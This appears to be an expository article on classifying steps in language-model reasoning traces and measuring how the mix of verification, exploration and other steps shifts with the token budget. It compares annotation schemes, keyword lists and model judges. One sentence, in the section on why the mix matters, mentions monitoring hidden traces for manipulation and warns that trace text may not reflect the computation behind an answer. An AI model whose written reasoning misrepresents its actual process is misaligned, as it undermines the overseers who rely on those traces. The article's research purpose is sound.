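# Step types in language-model reasoning traces, and how their mix changes with the compute budget

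## Reasoning traces, kinds of step and compute budgets

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model writes while it works on a problem, before it gives its final answer. A language model is a program that continues a text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write such a trace before answering.

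Traces can be very long. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, gave 100 olympiad-level mathematics problems to 15 models. The responses of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, averaged 9,250 tokens, against 690 for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that answers without a separate trace. Besides calculation, a trace includes plans, guesses, checks, changes of mind and remarks like "hmm". Researchers therefore cut traces into steps (sentences, paragraphs or longer spans, depending on the study) and label each step by its function in solving the problem. They can then study how the mix of step types changes with the token budget, the number of tokens a model may spend on reasoning.

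### How models came to write long traces

The practice began as a way of writing prompts. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few examples with written-out intermediate steps before a question. In one test question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After examples that gave only answers, the model output 27; after examples with steps, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and reached 9. Eight such examples more than doubled the largest models' scores on a set of grade-school word problems.

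Wei and colleagues also tested whether the extra tokens alone explained the gain. They had models replace the steps with as many dots as the needed equation had characters, and accuracy was about the same as with no steps. The gain therefore depended on what the tokens contained, at least for those models.

These early chains mostly ran straight from question to answer. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an ordinary model may write intermediate steps but often does not explore, and if its approach fails it does not go back and look for another. This changed with reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes outputs more likely when they earn a reward. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1. The company said that training had taught the model to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when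 the current one was not working. On AIME, a hard US high-school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with a single attempt each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. o1's accuracy kept rising as it used more computation per problem. OpenAI hid the raw traces and showed users a summary.

Outsiders were first able to examine such traces closely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and made its weights and reasoning public. R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, offers better evidence of how checking and revising originate. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, rewarded it only for correct final answers and for placing its reasoning between the required markers. During training, its accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew steadily longer. The team also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found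 that their number rose to five to seven times the initial count. "Wait" was nearly absent early on and spiked after training step 8,000.

Some of the new "waits" may simply reflect longer responses, although DeepSeek-AI interpret them roughly as the model discovering self-criticism. DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum output length at about step 8,200, and the responses jumped in length at that point. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-AI's base model, tested on 500 mathematics problems, already wrote "aha", "wait" and "verify the problem" before any reinforcement learning. The paper also reports more reflection in R1-Zero, though not reliably higher accuracy where reflection occurred. R1's developers first trained it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning, and Marjanović and colleagues warn that its apparently human patterns may owe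 a good deal to that curated data.

By late 2026, traces of this kind are standard. According to OpenAI's developer guide, they range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Anthropic no longer lets users turn off reasoning on several of its leading Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Neither company shows the raw text, so research on step types relies heavily on models with open traces, such as those from DeepSeek and Qwen.

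### A short trace, sentence by sentence

An invented example is easier to follow than a real trace of several pages. Suppose a yard holds 10 animals, all hens or goats, with 28 legs in total. How many are goats?

| | Sentence in the trace | Function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need to find how many of the 10 animals are goats. | Restating the problem |
| 2 | Maybe I could just guess numbers until the legs come to 28. | Exploration |
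| 3 | Five goats and five hens would have 30 legs, which is too many. | Calculation |
| 4 | Guessing could take a while, so I'll drop that and start again with an equation. | Backtracking |
| 5 | With g goats, the legs give 4g + 2(10 − g) = 28. | Setting up |
| 6 | That simplifies to 2g + 10 = 28, so g = 9. | Calculation, with a slip |
| 7 | Okay, nearly done. | Monitoring |
| 8 | But nine goats alone would have 36 legs, so 9 can't be right. | Verification |
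| 9 | I forgot to double the 10: it should be 2g + 20 = 28, so g = 4. | Self-correction |
| 10 | Four goats and six hens have 16 + 12 = 28 legs, which matches. | Verification |

Exploration is trying out a possible approach or hypothesis without yet committing to it, and the "maybe" about guessing is typical of how it sounds. Backtracking is leaving a line of work and returning to an earlier point. The trace abandons guessing and goes back to the problem as given. (One more guess, four goats, would have solved it. The label records a move, whether or not the move was wise.)

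Verification is checking a result, claim or assumption already in the trace. The check can fail, as with the nine goats, or pass, as with the four. The line about five goats and five hens also compares a number with 28, but it only works out a guess, because the claim that there were five goats had not yet appeared in the trace.

In self-correction, the model finds an error in an earlier step and replaces that step. For example, it might correct a mistake in simplifying an equation but keep the equation itself. In backtracking, it abandons the whole approach. Monitoring is commentary on how the work is going, such as "Okay, nearly done", that doesn't check any particular result.

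Definitions of these step types vary between papers. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) puts error correction and the abandonment of a path under a single label, so the fourth and ninth sentences would count as the same kind of step. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), verification covers only the check, and a change of course after a failed check counts as backtracking. Some sentences also fit more than one type. The one that drops guessing also announces a plan, so an annotator who can give each sentence only one label has to choose between the two.

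### Ways to change the budget

Researchers and users can make a trace longer or shorter in five main ways.

- They can cut it off: Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, insert the marker that ends the reasoning once it reaches a limit, and the model then has to answer with whatever it has.
- They can ask for brevity in the prompt, either with a number of tokens or steps or with a general request to think for a short time.
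- They can force the model to continue, which Muennighoff and colleagues do by suppressing the end marker and appending the word "Wait".
- They can choose an effort setting, a provider's control with levels such as low, medium and high, which changes how much a model reasons without fixing a number of tokens.
- They can retrain the model with a reward that penalises long traces or holds them to a limit.

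Each of these can alter more than length, which complicates any comparison between them.

### The question, and the two halves of the usual answer

A trace five times as long will usually contain more steps of every type, including calculations, plans and checks. A rise in the number of checks is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed how it works. Changes in the proportion of each step type are more informative.

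A statement that a model "verifies more" could mean that the count, density or share of its checks has risen. The count is how often a step type occurs in a trace, the density is how often it occurs per token, and the share is the fraction of all steps or tokens it takes up. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on a problem, with 10 checks of 20 tokens each. Given a larger budget, it writes 5,000 tokens on the same problem, with 30 checks of the same size. The count has tripled, but the density has fallen from 10 checks per thousand tokens to 6, and the share of tokens from 20% to 12%. If the 30 checks had been 40 tokens long, the share would have risen to 24%, but the density would still have fallen to 6.

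The question is whether the density or share of each step type changes, and in which direction, when the same model works on the same problems with a larger or smaller token budget. Word counts alone cannot answer this. In *Mid-Think* (2026), for example, the number of "waits" and the output length both rise with every increase in the budget.

It also matters that the traces being compared come from the same problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) breaks down two traces by DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of 18,599 tokens that ended in a correct answer and one of 94,254 tokens that ended in a wrong one. Most of the additional tokens in the longer trace went to pursuing a path already chosen, and few went to verification or exploration. This shows that a very long trace need not be full of checks and alternatives. But the two traces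 came from different problems and nobody had varied the budget, so the difference may reflect the problems, or the failure to solve one of them, more than the length.

A bigger budget is usually expected to bring more verification and more exploration. Muennighoff and colleagues write that appending "Wait" can lead the model to double-check its answer, and they append it "to encourage more exploration". Providers describe higher effort in similar terms. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* recommends the second-highest of its five effort levels for "extended exploration". *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that higher effort often brings more verification in agents, which are models that act through tools such as a code editor.

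The two halves need separate tests, because a model can check a lot without exploring. In Muennighoff and colleagues' example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and is about to stop. After the forced "Wait", it rereads the question, goes through the letters again and finds three. This is verification followed by self-correction, without exploration, because the model uses the same method throughout.

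Marjanović and colleagues annotated a trace in which DeepSeek-R1 works out how many bolts of fibre a robe needs if it takes 2 of blue and half that much white. The model reaches the right answer, 3, almost at once. It then repeatedly reconsiders the phrase "half that much", twice raising the possibility of another reading, and returns to 3 each time. Marjanović and colleagues call this rumination and found that it can hinder new exploration. Because the shares of all step types add up to 100%, a larger share for verification also means a smaller share for something else, which could well be exploration. Evidence that verification's share grows is therefore not evidence that exploration's share grows too.

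### Why the mix matters

Researchers study step types partly to understand how models reach their answers. Wei and colleagues described the chain of thought as a window on a model's behaviour, but left open how far the text reflects the computation behind the answer. OpenAI hoped to monitor o1's hidden traces for signs of manipulation, assuming they were faithful and legible. A profile of step types lets researchers compare thousands of pages of such text across models and settings. It relies on the same assumption, though a sentence that reads like a check may have had no effect on the answer.

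Users pay for reasoning tokens whether or not they can see them, so it matters to them what the tokens are used for. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) notes that a longer agent record shows that the agent used more computation, but not what the computation was for. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026), the extra tokens can go to a second pass over a finished attempt. One prompt instructs the model to find the earliest concrete error and recompute from there, and another instructs it to make at least two specific checks, such as substituting the result back into the problem. Users paying for a second pass would want to know whether a larger budget for the first pass already produces the same checks.

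The reverse problem arises when developers shorten traces to save money, since they may remove useful steps. *TRACES* (2026), a method for stopping a trace early, separates the checks made before the trace first reaches the correct answer from those made after, and treats the later ones as largely wasted. On problems the model solved, harder ones seemed to need more checks before the right answer appeared. Removing half of a trace could therefore barely affect accuracy or reduce it a great deal, depending on which half is removed. But only someone who already knows the answer can tell where the wasted checks begin, because a redundant check looks just like one that catches an error while the trace is still running.

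## Choosing the set of step types

Before measuring how much of a trace goes to verification, researchers have to decide which step types to use and what belongs under each. Published sets differ on both points. Some have no type for exploration, so they can't be used to test whether exploration grows with the compute budget. Nearly all have a type for verification, but the sentences it covers vary from set to set.

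### Four behaviours

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, wanted to know why reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. (With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.) Qwen ended up solving about 60% of the games and Llama about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues suspected that the two models had started out with different habits, and they defined four to look for:

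- Verification is the systematic checking of intermediate results ("Let's verify this result by...").
- Backtracking is the explicit revision of an approach after the model detects an error ("This approach won't work because...").
- Subgoal setting breaks a problem into manageable steps ("To solve this, we first need to...").
- Backward chaining works back from the desired outcome ("To reach the target of 75, we need a number divisible by...").

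They picked these step types because the steps depart from straight-line reasoning, are easy to recognise in text and resemble what people do. They mention drawing analogies and taking stock of one's own knowledge as possible additions, and don't present the list as complete.

To apply the set, they gave each trace to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to count the distinct occurrences of one behaviour at a time. This produces counts but no shares, because calculations, restatements and guesses get no label, so there is no total to divide by. The set also lacks a type for exploration. Backtracking is the closest, but it marks the point where a model abandons an approach, and a model can try five ideas in a row without writing that it has dropped the previous one.

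Gandhi and colleagues found that early in training, Qwen wrote remarks such as "8\*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it tried one combination after another until one worked, without writing any assessments. They call this implicit checking. A classifier that detects only written checks would count fewer of them here, even if the model were still comparing its results with the target.

### Episodes from people thinking aloud

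A much older set comes from research on mathematics teaching. Alan Schoenfeld (1985) used hundreds of hours of recordings of students talking aloud as they worked on unfamiliar problems. He divided their work into six kinds of episode: reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring and verifying. A later version added monitoring. His theory separates what solvers know from how they use it, and attributes much of an expert's advantage to how they use it.

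Schoenfeld's episodes are a better fit for traces that move back and forth between step types than older frameworks, such as the four phases of problem solving that George Pólya set out in 1945. Pólya's phases are teaching advice about how to proceed, while Schoenfeld's episodes describe what people actually do, including when they do it out of order.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models*, applied the seven episodes to DeepSeek-R1's solutions to 38 mathematics questions from the SAT, a US college admission test. They ran into a problem they call "Plan during Verify". While checking an answer, the model may plan how to check it, recall a theorem and do some arithmetic, so a long check contains many sentences that are not themselves checks. To handle this, they labelled each paragraph as general, explore or verify, and each sentence as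 one of the seven episodes, so that a sentence could be a plan within a paragraph of verification.

The same group later built ThinkARM, the scheme Li and colleagues used to compare 15 models. It drops the paragraph layer because a single unit is easier to count across 410,991 sentences. Li and colleagues describe this as a compromise for scale and do not argue that sentences are the better unit. They also added an eighth type for stating an answer, since developers train models to finish with an answer in a set format.

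| Type in ThinkARM | What belongs in it | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Restating the question or the given information | "We are given..." |
| Analyze | Recalling theory and drawing firm inferences, without concrete calculation | "This implies that..." |
| Plan | Committing to a next step or a strategy | "Next, we will..." |
| Implement | Calculating, substituting, listing cases | "Substituting x=2, we get..." |
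| Explore | Floating an idea without commitment | "Maybe we can try..." |
| Verify | Judging whether a result or method is correct, effective or simple | "Let me double-check..." |
| Monitor | Short remarks with no content about the problem | "Hold on." |
| Answer | Stating an answer to the problem, final or provisional | "The answer is..." |

Every sentence gets exactly one label. Verification and exploration have their own types, but backtracking and self-correction don't, so sentences that do either get the label that fits best. To find them, a researcher has to look at the order of the labels, for example at what comes after a failed check.

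### A codebook for agents

Much of what agents do is searching through files, running code, asking users questions and keeping notes, rather than reasoning about a written problem. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces Act-ONOMY, a three-level set of step types for agents, with 10 actions, 46 subactions and 120 leaf categories. The ten actions are grounding (exchanging information with users, tools or surroundings), retrieval, reasoning, planning, evaluating, deciding, executing, reflecting, learning and memory.

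Evaluating means judging quality or correctness. Its three subactions are judging against a reference answer, judging against goals or requirements, and judging without any ground truth. Reflecting is a separate action in which the agent examines its own process, including its failures.

Gao and colleagues began with the categories of an existing theoretical framework for language agents. They revised these against 565 sentences in which researchers described what agents do, taken from 20 papers. A language model suggested a category for each sentence, and six of the authors reviewed the suggestions. The number of actions rose from 6 to 13, then settled at 10.

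The resulting codebook draws much more on the literature than on records of agents' runs. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that papers may emphasise what an agent is designed to do ("the agent reflects") and omit small behaviours that appear only in those records. Their annotation tool partly corrects for this by proposing new subactions and leaves when nothing in the codebook fits.

### Letting the traces suggest the types

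With a fixed set, researchers find only what they thought to look for. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Thoughts Tell Who You Are*, start from the traces. Their method, LOT (short for LLM-proposed Open Taxonomy), compares two models and works in a loop:

1. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, reads two traces on the same question, one from each model, and describes in words what distinguishes them. It sees code names such as "Omelet" in place of the models' names, so that it can't rely on anything it has learned about them.
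2. It looks for these features in further traces. In one version it records only whether each feature occurs. In the other it labels every sentence, which also shows how often.
3. A simple statistical classifier learns to predict from the features which of the two models wrote a trace.
4. When the classifier gets a new pair wrong, the language model sees that pair with the correct names attached and proposes additional features. The loop ends once the set has stayed the same for 20 rounds in a row, or when it reaches a limit on the number of traces.

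Chen and colleagues ran LOT on 24,444 mathematics, science and code traces from 12 open models. For comparison, they had the same language model label the traces with Gandhi and colleagues' fixed list of four behaviours. LOT's features were on average 11.7 percentage points more accurate at telling large Qwen3 models from small ones, but the gain varied a lot between pairs of models. With frequencies included, the four behaviours told traces by AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus apart with 65% accuracy on one set of coding questions, compared with 95% for LOT. On another set of coding questions, they were nearly as good as LOT at telling AceReason from Qwen3-14B, with 90% accuracy compared with 92%.

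Some of the new features would have been hard to think of in advance. Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, a model whose developers trained its reasoning only on code, wrote a Python function for about a fifth of a set of mathematics problems, even when the question contained no code. Two text-only Qwen3 models tried to "visualize" molecules by writing out their structural formulas.

In one trace, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus works out that a program returns 9, then repeatedly goes over the instructions to make sure it will put the 9 between the right tags with no extra words. These format checks count as verification under most definitions, but they don't test whether 9 is correct. If a larger budget brought more of them, the verification share would rise even if the model checked its solution no more than before.

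On the harder questions, knowing which features occurred was often not enough to tell models apart, but knowing how often they occurred helped. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models may use similar strategies on these questions in different proportions, which is a good reason to measure the mix of step types and not just which types are present.

A drawback of LOT for that purpose is that it may never label behaviour that both models share, because it searches only for differences and stops once it has enough of them. If researchers used it on short and long traces by a single model, it would list some of the types that changed and leave out those that stayed the same. Each comparison also produces its own set of features. Five runs on one pair of models gave 93 features, which fell into 17 groups, and most groups turned up in at least four of the runs. That is fairly stable, but the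 prompt for new features includes the four behaviours as examples, so the search did not start entirely without preset types.

### Where one type ends and another begins

A change of course often follows a failed check, sometimes in the same sentence. Under Gandhi and colleagues' definitions, the check is verification and the change of course is backtracking. But they identify backtracking by text that contradicts and replaces earlier steps, so the category includes correcting a single mistake as well as abandoning a whole approach.

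Chen and colleagues changed the boundary between verification and backtracking when they defined the same four behaviours for their annotator. In their definitions, verification includes going back and correcting errors after a mismatch, and backtracking also includes correcting mistakes. A sentence that repairs an error therefore fits both. Because definitions can differ in this way, two studies can use the same four names but count different things.

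The line between verification and plain calculation is just as uncertain. Gandhi and colleagues gave their classifier "This sequence results in 1, which is not equal to 22" as an example of verification. If verification means checking a claim already made in the trace, this sentence doesn't count, because it only reports the result of a guess, like the five goats and five hens. Countdown consists mostly of trying combinations, so the choice of definition determines whether almost every failed attempt counts as verification.

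Some sentences only announce a check. The ThinkARM guidebook assigns "let's verify" to Verify rather than Plan, although the sentence itself checks nothing. Act-ONOMY has the same problem, as an example from Gao and colleagues shows. An agent had edited the code of Django, a web framework. It remarked that testing the change would be prudent, then that it could not run a Django server, and submitted the change anyway. The annotation tool labeled both remarks as evaluating, although the agent had run no test. Someone who wants to measure how much a model checks, rather than how much it talks about checking, should label announcements separately.

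A monitoring step has no content, unlike a verification step. Under Li and colleagues' annotation rules, "Wait" alone is Monitor, but "Wait, the problem says..." is Read, "Wait, but maybe..." is Explore, and a sentence beginning "Wait, we don't know" can be Verify. This is another reason why counting the word "wait" is a poor substitute for labelling. Oddly, "Did I make a mistake?" counts as Verify, even though it names no result and might just as well be a passing doubt.

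Planning and exploration both look ahead, but only planning commits to a next step. "Next, we will differentiate both sides" is a plan, while "Maybe we can try substituting different values" is exploration. Similarly, inferences made with certainty count as Analyze, and tentative ones count as Explore. "The triangle may have a right angle" would be Explore, and "the sides are 3, 4 and 5, so the triangle has a right angle" would be Analyze.

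These rules depend heavily on tone. A model that stopped writing "maybe" would appear to explore less, even if it tried just as many approaches. It might be safer to ask whether a sentence starts a new approach or continues the current one, although the annotator then has to follow the argument and not just the wording.

ThinkARM's rules also keep the Explore share small. The definition of Explore mentions trial calculations, but a sentence that contains a calculation is labeled Implement, even directly after "Maybe we can try". If a model suggests an idea in one sentence and works it through in the next thirty, only the first sentence is labeled Explore. The Explore share therefore reflects how often a model suggests ideas more than how much work it does on them. The paragraph labels in the SAT study by Li, Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring that work, since a whole paragraph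 could count as exploration.

### One passage under three schemes

Suppose a model must find a two-digit number whose digits add up to 9 and which increases by 27 when its digits are swapped. After reaching 45, it writes the six sentences below. The labels follow the published definitions, using Gandhi and colleagues' wording for the four behaviours and the ten-action level of Act-ONOMY.

| | Sentence | Four behaviours | ThinkARM | Act-ONOMY |
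|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before I answer 45, let me double-check it. | Verification | Verify | Reflecting |
| 2 | Swapping the digits gives 54. | None | Implement | Reasoning |
| 3 | That is 9 more than 45, not 27 more. | Verification | Verify | Evaluating |
| 4 | Did I make a mistake? | None | Verify | Reflecting |
| 5 | I took the digits to be 1 apart, but a rise of 27 means they are 3 apart. | Backtracking | Analyze | Reflecting |
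| 6 | So they are 3 and 6, and the answer is 36. | None | Answer | Reasoning |
| | **Share of verification** | **2 of 6 (33%)** | **3 of 6 (50%)** | **1 of 6 (17%)** |

The schemes agree only on the third sentence, in which the model compares a result with what the problem requires. The doubt in the fourth sentence counts as verification in ThinkARM and reflection in Act-ONOMY, but matches none of the four behaviours. ThinkARM has no category that properly fits the correction in the fifth sentence, and Analyze is the closest.

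Several of these labels are debatable. The first sentence matches Act-ONOMY's leaf for checking oneself before acting, which falls under reflecting. But an annotator could also choose evaluating, as the tool did when the Django agent called testing prudent, and the share would then be 33%. If a researcher treats reflecting as a form of verification, the share is 67%. Under Chen and colleagues' wording of the four behaviours, the correction can count as verification, which raises that column from 33% to 50%. And if the six sentences form one paragraph, all of it could count as verification under the SAT study's paragraph labels.

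Because the text is the same throughout, the model doesn't cause any of these differences. A higher verification share in one paper than in another is therefore evidence of a change in behaviour only if both papers used the same types and the same rules.

### Matching the set to the question

To measure how the mix of step types changes with the compute budget, researchers need a set that separates verification from exploration and has labels for the remaining steps. The three sets differ in how well they do this.

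| | Four behaviours | ThinkARM | Act-ONOMY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Own type | Own type | Mostly evaluating |
| Exploration | None | Own type, for tentative sentences | Scattered over reasoning and planning |
| Backtracking | Own type | None | Partly planning |
| Self-correction | Part of backtracking | None | A leaf of reflecting |
| Monitoring | None | Own type | Partly reflecting |

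ThinkARM is the closest fit for mathematics. The four behaviours suit a narrower question, such as whether training has made a model check or backtrack more often. LOT is most useful before labelling, for finding what a fixed set leaves out. A researcher might run it on a sample of short and long traces, notice something like the format checks, and add a type for them before labelling the rest.

More types give more detail but also more disagreement between annotators. In a study by Gao and colleagues, two people labelled the same 90 quotations from agents' records. They chose the same action for 86% of the quotations but the same leaf, the most specific category, for only 30%. Rare types are also a problem, because a few doubtful labels can double or halve a small share. However, annotators can merge fine types later, whereas splitting a coarse type means reading the traces again. It therefore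 makes sense to label somewhat more finely than the final comparison requires and to report the merged types. Li and colleagues use eight types to show the overall course of a solution, and they regard a 28-element scheme by Kargupta and colleagues, which picks out local behaviour, as a complement.

The subject matter also limits the choice. Schoenfeld's episodes come from mathematics, and both studies that applied them to models used mathematics problems. In code, some common steps don't clearly fit one episode. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B often simulates a program on example inputs. This could be implementing, because the model is carrying out operations, or verifying, if it already has a view of what the program does. Gandhi and colleagues found that backtracking and verification were the most important behaviours in Countdown. They expect this to vary by task, and leave open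 whether the same behaviours would matter most in programming or creative writing.

Researchers studying agents must also decide whether to label tool calls. Running a test may be the most thorough check in the record, but the agent need not write about it, so a set of step types that covers only written thoughts would miss it. Act-ONOMY covers both the thoughts and the actions in each turn, but its codebook lists running code under grounding, with examples that include a program that runs tests to find errors. A researcher who measures verification by the share of steps labeled evaluating could therefore miss those checks. An earlier analysis of SWE-agent, an agent that repairs software, categorized only the agent's commands, using types such as reproducing a bug, locating it, editing and submitting. These categories describe the progress of a repair well, but don't show when the agent was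 weighing one approach against another.

Labels on single steps also leave out what each step refers to. Graph schemes such as *ReasoningFlow* (2025) label the links between steps as well. In the passage about the two-digit number, one link would run from the third sentence back to the answer 45, and another from the fifth sentence to the earlier assumption that the digits are 1 apart. With these links, a reader can tell ten checks on ten different claims from ten checks on the same claim. When DeepSeek-R1 kept returning to the phrase "half that much" in the problem about the robe, a plain list of labels could record each return as more verification, whereas a graph would show that they all lead back to the same few words. Graphs are harder to annotate, because the annotator has to work out which earlier step each sentence refers to, and in a long trace that step may be thousands of tokens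 back.

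## Splitting a trace into steps and labelling them

After choosing a set of step types, researchers have to obtain the traces, split them into steps, label each step and compare a sample of the labels with human ones. Mistakes at any of these stages can change the measured mix of step types even if the model's reasoning hasn't changed.

### Getting the trace

Open-weight models output their reasoning in full. OpenAI's GPT-OSS, for example, puts one marker before its analysis and another before its final answer, as the blog post *what is reasoning* shows. A short program can use these markers to separate the two.

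OpenAI and Anthropic hide the raw text of their models' reasoning. OpenAI offers a summary instead, and Anthropic returns a summary or, by default on many models, an empty field. Summaries are poor material for measuring the mix of steps, because the summarizer determines how many doubts and repeated checks are left in.

A final answer alone shows even less of the reasoning. Li and colleagues could label only the visible answers of three commercial reasoning models, where exploration took up less than 1% of the tokens, compared with 9% in DeepSeek-R1's full responses. Final answers normally leave out ideas that didn't work, so the gap doesn't show that the commercial models explored less.

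Even with a full trace, researchers have to decide whether to include the write-up that follows it. Li and colleagues included it. Including it can distort comparisons between budgets. Suppose checks make up 20% of a model's reasoning at every length, and the model always adds a 500-token write-up with no checks. Checks then make up 10% of the response when the reasoning is 500 tokens long and 18% when it is 4,500 tokens long, although the reasoning has the same mix in both cases.

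### Cutting it into steps

Sentences are the simplest unit, because a program can find most of their boundaries from punctuation (formulas, decimals and code cause some errors). However, splitting by sentence breaks a long check into many steps. Paragraphs keep the check together, but their boundaries depend on where the model puts its line breaks.

Another option is to train a model to find the boundaries. *Language Matters* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to mark where each step ended in about 3,300 traces, then trained a much smaller model to decide at every line break whether a new step begins. The smaller model reached an F1 score of about 96%. F1 combines the fraction of predicted boundaries that are right with the fraction of true boundaries found. The true boundaries here are the ones GPT-4o marked, so the score doesn't measure how often a person would have agreed.

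Tam and colleagues used a language model to sort the resulting steps into Gandhi and colleagues' four behaviours, labelling the rest "Others". They compared this with the original method, which counts the behaviours over the whole trace. The averages below are for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on R1's outputs, on 500 mathematics problems in English.

| Behaviour | Counting over the whole trace | Splitting first, then labelling |
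|---|---|---|
| Subgoal setting | 6.02 | 2.73 |
| Backtracking | 4.66 | 0.76 |
| Verification | 6.90 | 7.27 |
| Backward chaining | 2.45 | 0.016 |

Checks outnumber backtracks by about 3 to 2 with one method and by almost 10 to 1 with the other. Tam and colleagues attribute the higher counts to the whole-trace method counting repeated steps more than once. That may be part of the reason, but their own method also allows only one label per step and includes "Others" as a fallback, so the methods differ in more than how they split the trace.

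Measuring each step type's share in tokens rather than in steps makes the result less sensitive to how the trace is split. A 60-token check adds 60 tokens to the total for checks whether it is split into one step or five, as long as all five are labelled as checks.

### Keyword lists

The cheapest annotator is a program that searches for words. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, used a fixed list to follow how models' habits changed during training, and reported matches per 1,000 tokens. Some of its entries are:

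| Behaviour | General cues | Cues for science questions | Cues for coding questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | wait; actually; mistake; let me recheck | | |
| Self-verification | check; confirm; double-check; make sure | dimensional analysis; order of magnitude; rule out | edge case; dry run; simulate |
| Strategy switching | another approach; instead; let's try | dimensional analysis; by symmetry; rule out | binary search; sorting; hash map |

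"Rule out" and "dimensional analysis" can each count as both verification and a switch of strategy. "Let me recheck" counts as backtracking, but "double-check" counts as verification. "Binary search" counts as a switch of strategy even if the model has been using binary search from the start. Ren and colleagues treat strategy switching only as auxiliary evidence.

Ordinary words cause false matches too. A word problem could include "the passengers wait 12 minutes" or "she pays with a check for $40", where "wait" and "check" don't signal reflection. The list in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes "evaluate" and "analyze", but "evaluate the integral" is an instruction to calculate. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) found "but" and "maybe" among the most frequent reflection words in three further models, and took this overlap as a sign that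 its fixed list works for all of them. But the overlap doesn't show that these words introduce a reflection each time.

A keyword list also misses checks that contain none of its words, such as "Nine goats alone would have 36 legs." Even with a long list, one word can account for most of the matches. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched for 17 terms, and "wait" made up about 97% of the matches in DeepSeek-R1's outputs. A model that doubted itself as often but usually wrote "hmm, is that right?" would score close to zero.

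Researchers can build a better list of phrases from real traces. *Conditional Advantage Estimation for Reinforcement Learning in Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to collect phrases from 10,000 responses by Qwen3-32B, then removed common conjunctions, very short words and ambiguous phrases. This left 334 patterns for verification, 1,036 for subgoal setting and 532 for backtracking. Such a list still reflects the typical wording of the model that wrote the responses.

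*ReflCtrl* (2025) is one of the few papers to measure how well keywords identify reflective steps. It labelled a step as reflective if it contained "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively", and compared these labels with a language model's judgments on 1,000 traces of grade-school mathematics. Precision was 64.8%, so about a third of the flagged steps were false alarms. Recall was 59.0%, so the keywords missed about two fifths of the steps that the judge considered reflective. The keywords still flagged 91% as many steps as the judge did (recall divided by precision), because the false alarms nearly made up for the misses. A keyword count can therefore be close to the judge's total even when many individual labels are wrong, but only while the two kinds of error roughly balance.

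### Language-model judges

A language model can label steps by what they do in context, without needing a particular word. For each batch of sentences, Li and colleagues gave their annotator, OpenAI's GPT-5, the following material:

- a guidebook with a definition, typical wording and examples for each of the eight types
- the mathematics problem and the whole response
- the preceding sentences with the labels they had already received
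- the new sentences, numbered, with an instruction to return a short reason and a label for each one

The annotator needs context because the same words can belong to different types of step. "So x = 4" might be the result of a calculation, a provisional answer to the problem, or the end of a check that confirms an earlier 4. Showing the annotator its previous labels helps it stay consistent but can also spread mistakes. If it mislabels the start of a passage as a check, it may label the calculations that follow as part of that check.

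Li and colleagues asked the annotator to give a reason for each label, to make the labels more reliable. Their output format puts the reason first, so the annotator has to describe what the sentence does before picking a type. Tam and colleagues also asked for the reason first. Reasons also help reviewers, who can see which rule the annotator applied and fix the guidebook if the rule was unclear. However, a label can still be wrong when the reason for it is plausible.

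Judges struggle with very fine distinctions and with long texts. Tam and colleagues first tried richer sets of types, but found that the models they used couldn't classify steps that finely. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* used GPT-4o-mini to filter out incidental keyword matches and to find reflection that used none of the keywords. The paper warns that this judge still misclassifies responses, particularly long and complex ones, and gives an example where it detected self-reflection that wasn't there.

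### Clustering without labels

Researchers can also let a program group similar phrases and name the groups afterwards. *ReasonOps* (Lee, Queen and Zou, 2026) did this on a large scale, using only the first three words of sentences.

1. They collected responses from 12 reasoning models to eight sets of questions in mathematics, science, code and general reasoning. After they removed malformed traces and those that had been cut off, 44,662 were left.
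2. They took the first three words of every sentence, ignoring numbers, symbols and capital letters. "Let me verify that 9 works" becomes "let me verify".
3. They kept an opening only if it occurred in at least 100 traces and at least three of the eight question sets, and if all three words were among the 2,000 most common in the corpus. The last filter removes frequent but technical openings such as "the double bond". This left 5,464 openings.
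4. They cut each trace wherever a sentence began with one of these openings. The resulting piece, called a span, also includes any following sentences up to the next such opening.
5. A small language model turned each opening into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that phrases with similar meanings had similar numbers.
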